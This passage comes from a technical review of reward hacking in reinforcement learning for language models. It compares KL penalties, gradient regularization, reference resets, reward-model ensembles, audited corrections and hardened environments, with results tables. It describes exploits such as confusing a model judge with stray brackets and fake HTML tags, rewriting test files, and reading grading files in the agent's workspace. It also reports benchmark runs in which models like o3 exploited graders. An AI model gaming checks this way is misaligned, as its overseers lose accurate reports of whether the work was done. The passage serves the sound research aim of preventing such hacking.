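| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |

The penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points under the rules and kept the larger model from collapsing under the judge. With the model sizes swapped, the changes were much smaller. The larger model lost only half a point under the rules, and the smaller model gained 3.5 points under the judge, about the size of the variation between its three runs. Ackermann and colleagues report no such variation for the larger model, but its gap of more than 50 points under the judge is unlikely to be chance.

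Without a penalty, the smaller model learned to confuse the judge with superfluous brackets and made-up HTML tags. The theoretical optimum suggests why a penalty can prevent such hacks and still let the model learn correct answers. At that optimum, a gap in reward multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response over the lower-scoring one by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$. Here $\beta$ was 0.05. A correct answer earned up to 2 points more than a wrong one under the rules, which gives a factor of up to $e^{40}$, so the penalty hardly limits the shift toward correct answers. If a hack scored only 0.1 points more than a correct answer, the factor would be $e^2$, or about 7. A hack that started out a million times rarer than the correct answer would then stay very rare.

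This explains the rescue but not the 8 points that the smaller model lost under the rules. At that penalty weight, the theoretically best policy would solve almost every problem that the reference policy ever solves. The theory is only a rough guide here, because the training code adds an estimate of the penalty to the loss. The more likely cause is slow training. Ackermann and colleagues note that a KL penalty slows training in practice, and a model that starts at 3 percent accuracy has to improve a lot. They also took the penalty weight from their other experiments without tuning it for GSM8K, so the model might have lost fewer points with a smaller weight.

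The KL penalty did not make the judge any harder to game. With the same penalty, the larger model reached 72.4 percent under the rules and 55.5 percent under the judge. Its reference policy protected it, because that policy already solved more than a third of the problems and seldom wrote the kind of text that confuses the judge.

### Why many RLVR recipes dropped the penalty

GRPO, the algorithm behind much of RLVR, originally included a KL penalty, and many developers have since removed it. Ackermann and colleagues cite GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 as examples of language models trained without the penalty, and Kimi K2 as an example of one whose developers kept it to stabilize training.

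*Olmo 3* (2025) describes removing the KL penalty as common practice. The Olmo team removed it to let the policy change more freely and found that this led to neither over-optimization nor instability. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which presents a model for science and mathematics problems, reports leaving the penalty out because the team's two GPUs didn't have enough memory for both the policy and the reference model. Liu and colleagues left it out by default because it hadn't improved performance.

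The usefulness of a KL penalty also depends on the type of reward. Unlike a reward model, a program that compares the final answer with a known solution works just as well on text that differs from the reference policy's, so there is less reason to keep the trained policy close to the reference. If a pass/fail check is faulty, the penalty offers limited protection, because at the theoretical optimum, responses that exploit the fault make up the same share of passing responses to each prompt as they do under the reference policy.

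Others have had more trouble than the Olmo team when training without a KL penalty. *ARMOR* (2026) describes a failure late in RLVR training in which the reward keeps rising while accuracy on separate validation problems collapses. It also warns that the usual KL penalty can still let a policy collapse onto a few high-reward patterns.

In image generation, where learned reward models are common, *GRPO-Guard* (2025) describes a heavy KL penalty as a common way to reduce over-optimization, but one that can also slow improvement in both the proxy score and true quality.

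### What training does away from the optimum

Real training may never reach the theoretical optimum. Li and colleagues measured how far training was from that optimum on a task small enough to compute the probability of every possible answer at every step.

The task has 64 multiplication problems, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9, and the model answers each with a two-digit number. The checker accepts the correct product and one particular wrong number for each problem. At one extreme, every problem has a different wrong number, and at the other, all 64 share the same one. The checker makes the same number of errors in both versions. The researchers trained the model, a tiny transformer with about 100,000 parameters, to give the accepted wrong answers some of the time. Before reinforcement learning, it was right 44 percent of the time, and wrong answers made up about 13 percent of its passing responses,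 averaged over the problems.

At the theoretical optimum, that share would stay at 13 percent in every version. The main experiment had no KL penalty. When each problem had its own wrong number, the share fell to 2.5 percent and the model ended up 97 percent accurate. When all the problems had the same wrong number, the share averaged 16 percent across ten runs, ranging from 2 to 56 percent, and accuracy was 84 percent.

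Sharing a wrong number across problems has an effect because one network answers them all. Suppose the checker accepts 37 as the answer to 6 × 7 but not to any other problem. Whenever the model answers 37 to one of the other 63 problems, the checker rejects it, and training makes 37 less likely. Because the problems share parameters, 37 also becomes less likely for 6 × 7, where the checker would have accepted it. If the checker accepts 37 for every problem, training on each one makes 37 more likely for all of them. Li and colleagues confirmed this by giving each problem its own copy of the network. Sharing a wrong number then had no effect, and accuracy stayed at 96 percent even when all the problems shared one.

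Changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, could reverse the outcome. The table shows the average change in the share of wrong answers over ten runs, in percentage points.

| Learning rate | Each problem has its own wrong number | All problems share one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −10.3 | −5.1 |
| 0.001 | −10.2 | +2.8 |
| 0.003 | −9.8 | +60.0 |
| 0.01 | +21.0 | +86.9 |

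Sharing made hacking worse at every learning rate, but whether hacks became more or less common than before training depended on the learning rate. This was not visible in the proxy reward, because in the version with one shared number, the checker accepted at least 99.7 percent of the model's answers at all four learning rates. Practical training can therefore produce far fewer hacks than the theoretical optimum, or far more.

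Whether a KL penalty helps or hurts therefore depends on which way training is drifting, and an engineer who doesn't know the direction can't predict the effect. A strong penalty pulls the policy back towards the theoretical optimum, and so towards its starting mix of right and wrong answers. When each problem had its own wrong number, a penalty weight of 0.3 undid the whole reduction in hacking and lowered accuracy from 98 to 82 percent. In the runs where hacking rose by 60 points, the same pull should help, because it would bring hacking down from above 70 percent towards 13 percent.

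Li and colleagues also derived a rough rule for the direction of the drift. It uses the total probability that the model gives to a wrong answer across all problems, and the fraction of that total that falls on problems where the checker accepts the answer. One part of the training update makes the answer more likely when this fraction is above the model's current pass rate, and less likely when it is below. If the fraction is 50 percent, this part would promote the answer while the model passes 40 percent of the time and suppress it once the model passes 60 percent. The full rule also weights each problem by how strongly its updates affect the others. Other parts of the update are about as large, so the rule can suggest the direction of the drift but can't predict where training ends.

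Which of a checker's errors researchers fix can matter more than how many they fix. In another experiment, the checker accepted two wrong numbers on each problem, one that was the same on every problem and one that differed between problems. Both repairs eliminated 64 mistakes, but the trained model was 99 percent accurate when the researchers removed the shared error and 91 percent accurate when they removed the varying ones. Tripling the learning rate widened the gap from 8 percentage points to 38.

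Li and colleagues suggest that this could explain why earlier studies of RLVR disagree. In Zhang's experiment, weak Python tests did little harm, and the wrong programs they accepted differed from task to task. The hack that spread in Khalifa and colleagues' number task was rewriting the test file, which works on every problem. The explanation is untested on language models of that size, where a shared error is more likely to be a way of cheating than a single repeated string.

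## Fixes that reduced reward hacking and what they relied on

A KL penalty keeps the policy near the model it started from, which helps only if that model behaves well. Gradient regularization lets the policy move freely away from that model but discourages it from entering regions where the proxy reward rises steeply. An engineer can add it without knowing anything about the task, and it usually beat a KL penalty in its first tests on language models. It is the strongest counterexample so far to the claim that generic fixes rarely correct a wrong objective.

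### Penalizing steep gradients

Ackermann and colleagues train the policy to maximize

$$J_R(\theta) - \gamma\,\lVert\nabla_\theta J_R(\theta)\rVert^2,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term is large where a small change in the parameters would change the proxy reward a lot. To estimate its effect, the training code computes the gradient, moves the parameters a tiny distance along it and computes the gradient again. Both calculations use the same responses, so the extra cost is small. In one setup an update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, while writing the responses took 7.4 seconds.

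A policy with a single parameter shows how the penalty can block a hack. Suppose the parameter sets the probability $p$ of some new behaviour through a logistic curve, and the new behaviour earns $\Delta$ more than the old one. Following the exact gradient of the penalized objective gives

$$\dot\theta = \Delta\,p(1-p)\,\big[1 - 2\gamma\Delta\,p(1-p)(1-2p)\big].$$

Without the penalty, the new behaviour always takes over. With $\gamma = 4$, it still takes over if it earns 1 more than the old behaviour, though more slowly at first. If it earns 2 more, the bracket reaches zero and training stalls when $p$ is about 8 percent. The penalty therefore blocks behaviours with a large, sudden payoff. An exploit of a reward model often has such a payoff, but a newly discovered correct method might too.

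### From a flat optimum to an accurate reward

Ackermann and colleagues argue in three steps that the penalty favours places where the proxy is accurate:

1. Penalizing the gradient steers training towards flat maxima, where small changes to the parameters barely lower the proxy reward.
2. At a flat maximum, the policy rarely produces two similar responses with very different proxy scores.
3. If the true reward changes smoothly, similar responses deserve similar scores, so a large gap between their proxy scores must be an error.

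They make the third step precise by using the proxy to predict which of two responses people would prefer. Suppose similar responses differ by at most $d$ in true reward. Let $P$ be the probability that two of the policy's responses are similar but have proxy scores more than $K$ apart, with $K$ larger than $d$. The proxy's prediction loss then exceeds the loss of the true reward by at least

$$2\,\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(d)\big)^2\,P,$$

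where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. With $d = 0.1$ and $K = 2$, people would prefer the better response at most 52 percent of the time, while the proxy predicts at least 88 percent. If 10 percent of pairs are like this, the excess loss is at least 0.025.

This is only a lower limit on the error. Removing the sharp pairs lowers the limit to zero, but a proxy that changes smoothly can still be badly wrong. Ackermann and colleagues state that their argument covers only errors at sharp peaks.

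The second step also assumes continuous actions, a smooth proxy and a policy that adds Gaussian noise of fixed variance to an average action. A language model instead chooses from a fixed list of tokens, and someone has to define what makes two texts similar. Ackermann and colleagues suggest using closeness in meaning, but acknowledge that a math problem may have only one acceptable answer and no partial credit. The support for using the method on language models is therefore mostly experimental.

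### Resetting the reference policy

The early experiments used a modified KL penalty, replacing the reference policy with the current policy about every 200 steps. At the theoretical optimum, each period between resets multiplies the odds of a better-scoring response by the same factor, so $k$ periods with weight $\beta$ reach the same result as one long run with weight $\beta/k$. For example, five periods at $\beta = 0.3$ are equivalent to one run at 0.06. In theory, resets should therefore have no advantage over a weaker penalty.

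In practice they often helped a lot. The table shows how often a gold reward model preferred the models' summaries of Reddit posts to a reference summary.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed KL penalty | KL penalty with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

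Ackermann and colleagues compared resets at 0.3 with a fixed penalty at 0.06. The proxy rewards were similar, as the theory predicts, but the gold score was clearly higher with resets. Gradually lowering the penalty weight during training helped less than resetting.

Their explanation is that training between resets settles into flat regions. After each reset, the size of the gradient jumped and then fell, and the reward model's error on the policy's responses fell with it. This evidence is a correlation within training runs. They also suggest that each new reference may keep the policy near a good region it has already found. If so, resets are risky, because a policy that has begun to hack would become the next reference.

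### Results with the gradient penalty

Penalizing the gradient is a cleaner test because it needs no reference policy. With this penalty, the models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters reached win rates of 18.5, 29.2 and 59.2 percent on general instructions, which was 1.6, 1.6 and 6.4 points higher than with a KL penalty. Some of that advantage could come from tuning, but Ackermann and colleagues list only one penalty strength for the largest model, which gained the most. They repeated the whole process twice more for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the gradient penalty beat the KL penalty every time. Resets did best in the run with the most accurate reward model.

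In the school mathematics experiment, a KL penalty kept one model from exploiting an easily fooled judge. The table shows that experiment's test accuracy with the gradient penalty and the gain over each alternative.

| Reward and model size | Accuracy | Gain over no penalty (points) | Gain over KL penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, 0.5B | 56.2% | 4.1 | 12.0 |
| Rules, 1.5B | 75.7% | 2.8 | 3.3 |
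| Model judge, 0.5B | 41.0% | 20.3 | 16.8 |
| Model judge, 1.5B | 67.8% | 65.9 | 12.3 |

The gains under the rules probably come from better optimization, since the rules already scored correct answers above wrong ones. Results from a harder mathematics test, also scored by rules, support this. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy on the hardest questions fell from 15.2 to 14.3 percent without a penalty and rose from 15.4 to 16.2 percent with it. Ackermann and colleagues call the drop reward hacking, but by Ng's test it is mostly an optimization failure, because answering those questions correctly would have received a higher reward.

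The gradient penalty's larger gains under the judge are the main evidence that it reduced reward hacking. The penalty made the judge's errors harder to exploit but did not remove them. With the penalty, a model trained with the judge still ended below one trained with the rules, by 15 points at the smaller size and 8 points at the larger size.

One result suggests that the gradient penalty does more than weaken the optimization. In a summarization run with a strong penalty, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's responses than it had been at the start of training, which neither a KL penalty nor resets achieved. Weaker optimization alone would at best have kept the initial accuracy, so training had probably moved the policy toward responses that the reward model scored more accurately.

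The flatness theory may not explain the whole gain. The training code reuses old responses for the second gradient, although the formula requires new ones. When Ackermann and colleagues sampled new responses, the best win rate on a summarization task fell from 58.4 to 53.0 percent. They attribute the drop to extra noise, but they ran each setting only once, so chance may also have contributed.

### Flat but wrong

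Ackermann and colleagues warn that the proxy may have flat but incorrect maxima. The penalty could then cause reward hacking, and a small gradient would be misleading evidence that the reward was accurate. They did not see this in their experiments and knew of no proxy with such maxima.

In coding tasks, the hack may well sit on a flatter maximum than the honest solution. A model that rewrites the test file passes no matter what the rest of its program looks like, while one wrong character can make an honest program fail. Small changes would therefore lower the honest solution's reward more than the hack's. Ackermann and colleagues tested on summaries, general instructions and mathematics, where the model couldn't edit its own tests.

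Moya and colleagues tested the penalty on a simulated task where hacks have no special sharpness. The task has eight prompts, each with 16 correct responses, 16 hacks and 16 responses that the checker rejects. The checker gives correct responses and hacks the same reward, and the policy starts out equally likely to produce each of the three types. Hacks became more common under gradient regularization, as they did under ordinary training, with both a simple policy and a small neural network.

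They then counted how often training reduced hacks without reducing correct responses, first with the original labels and then with the "hack" and "correct" labels swapped. Without the penalty, this never happened under the original labels and always happened under the swapped ones. At the highest penalty strength they tried, it happened less than 25 percent of the time under the original labels and never under the swapped ones. Changing the strength changed which labelling benefited, as their impossibility result would suggest.

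The simulation doesn't meet the flatness theorem's conditions, so it doesn't contradict the theorem. Gradient regularization relies on the reward's errors sitting on sharp peaks. That seems to hold for a small language model that makes errors on odd brackets and made-up tags. The method doesn't help when a hack and a correct answer pass the same check equally well.

### Reward models that disagree

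An engineer can also look for errors by training several reward models and checking where their scores differ. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same comparisons, changing only the random starting values and the order of the data. They combined the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

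Suppose all five models give an honest response a score of 2. One model wrongly gives a hack 8, while the other four give it 1. The hack's mean score is 2.4, so averaging still ranks it above the honest response. Taking the lowest score gives the hack 1, and subtracting half the variance from the mean gives it about −1.5, so both of these rules rank the honest response higher. If all five models make the same mistake and give the hack 3, all three rules rank the hack higher.

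The experiment used the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues, and some runs added errors to 25 percent of the comparisons to imitate human disagreement. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, the two cautious rules did not over-optimize, but the mean did when the comparisons contained errors. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimization but needed a KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it completely. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which substantially lowered the final quality.

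These ensembles used no more information about the goal than a single reward model. Models with different initializations tend to score a response differently when the comparisons provide little information about it, so disagreement shows where the data don't determine the reward. In this experiment, the gold model's preferences were correct by definition and the added errors were random. Tastes that people share, such as a liking for flattery, would bias all five models in the same direction.

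Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking, and that they worked better when the models were pretrained separately, not just fine-tuned separately. Some hacks survived because every model in the ensemble made similar errors. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) also concludes that ensembles can't eliminate the problem without more information about responses unlike those in the training data.

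Later ensemble designs mostly reduce the computation required. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles whose models share one network and differ only in the last layer, and others that add small trainable adapters to the shared network. In one comparison it cites, the ensembles with adapters protected better against reward hacking. This may be because adapters let the models' errors differ more, but the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

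Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, measure how much shared errors cost. If $n$ judges have errors of equal size and each pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, averaging their scores reduces the error as much as averaging

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges would. In their tests, four judges were worth about 1.5. The formula then implies a correlation of about 0.56, and at that correlation no number of judges is worth more than 1.8. The estimate of 1.5 may be too low, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another imperfect judge, whose own mistakes look like errors shared by the whole panel.

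There is also a proof that the judges' scores alone can't reveal an error shared by every judge. Suppose every judge adds a point for a confident tone. The scores would be the same if confident answers really were a point better, so telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence about quality.

On school mathematics problems, a panel of five judges picked one of 32 answers from a very weak model. Selecting by average score gave a correct answer for 10 percent of problems, compared with about 37 percent for a perfect judge. Panels of five beat single judges by 2.8 percentage points on average, and none of the more elaborate methods of combining scores clearly beat averaging.

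### Auditing a sample of accepted responses

Moya and colleagues obtain outside evidence by auditing responses that passed the checker to find out whether they are really correct. Training then makes the hacks found by the audits less likely. Because one network produces all the responses, this can also make correct responses less likely, so the researchers add a projection step.

The projection removes any part of the correction that would change the overall pass rate, so any probability the correction takes from hacks has to go to correct responses. For example, a raw correction might lower hacks by 3 percentage points and correct responses by 1, while a projected one might lower hacks by 2 points and raise correct responses by 2.

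The theorem assumes that the audits cover every hack the policy produces during training, and that the correction is stronger than the pressure towards hacks from the checker's reward. Partial coverage can be enough if reducing the audited hacks also reduces the others. One way to achieve this is to audit at random and give each audited hack more weight. For example, if every passing response has a one-in-four chance of being audited, each hack found counts four times. The guarantee doesn't cover types of hack that auditors never examine or that they mistake for correct work.

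The test of the correction used a small language model that replaces digits according to a rule. The rule might turn 1 into 21 and 2 into 12, so that six digits become twelve. The checker examines only the last two digits. Every prompt also contains a hint that ends correctly but is wrong earlier, so copying the hint passes the check. Before reinforcement learning, the model was correct 30.5 percent of the time and hacked 39.1 percent of the time.

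| Training | Passes the checker | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| Projected correction, all passing responses audited | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| Raw correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% |

Most of the improvement came from the audits, since the raw correction did about as well without the projection by the end. The projection mainly helped earlier. After five of the 20 rounds with full auditing, the model was correct 85 percent of the time with projection and 66 percent without it.

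Auditing a quarter of passing responses took only 72 labels per run on average, but this task was easy to audit. A program could check every answer, and the model had one obvious way to cheat. In a large coding project, an auditor might need hours to find a hidden fault, and the next hack might look quite different.

### Making cheating harder

Designers can also change the environment so that a shortcut no longer works. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured the effect on 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models worked with files and programming tools on tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up code. The standard environment followed common practice, where grading files often sit in the agent's workspace.

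The hardened environment restricted the agent's file access and protected everything the grader relied on. The grader rejected malformed output and checked that the agent had completed the required steps. Some intermediate results varied at random. The share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent. Task success, which Thaman measured by recomputing the results on hidden data, hardly changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent. Protecting the grader and restricting file access were the most effective single changes, but the combination worked much better than either.

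Much of this is ordinary computer security, and an engineer could reuse it on many tasks. But someone still has to decide which files the agent should see, which steps matter and what counts as a correct result. These decisions add information about the goal that the original environment did not enforce.

Thaman tested finished models and didn't train any in the hardened environment, so the results show fewer ways to cheat, but not what a policy would learn from many attempts to find the remaining ones. The closest evidence on training is the train-puzzle experiment by Helff and colleagues, but their stricter checker blocked a hack that its designers already knew about.

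Harder tasks can also increase the pressure to cheat. When Thaman made the tasks harder without adding shortcuts, the exploit rate rose for all 13 models. It rose from 11.8 to 19.6 percent for o3 and from 0 to 1.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, although an increase as small as the second could be chance for a single model. Thaman's detection rules may miss new kinds of exploit, and he expects hardening environments against exploits to become less effective unless designers keep improving it as models improve.

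### The fixes compared

The gains in this table come from different tasks and measures, so they don't rank the fixes against each other.

| Fix | What it needs to know or assume about the goal | What it gained | When it should fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient regularization | Errors in the proxy sit on sharper peaks than good behaviour does | 67.8% accuracy with a model judge, against 55.5% with a KL penalty and 1.9% with no penalty | A hack works across many similar responses, or earns the same reward as correct work |
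| Reference resets | Each new reference policy is a better anchor than the last | 8 to 16 points in win rate for three of four models, nothing for the fourth | The policy already hacks when it becomes the reference |
| Reward-model ensembles | The models make different errors | No over-optimization in best-of-n sampling with the cautious rules, and less of it with PPO | All the models share an error |
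| Audit correction | Correct labels for a sample of passing responses | 95.2% correct, against 2.2% with ordinary training | Auditors miss a hack or never examine that type of response |
| Hardened environment | Which files, steps and results are legitimate | Exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs | A model finds a route that the designers overlooked |
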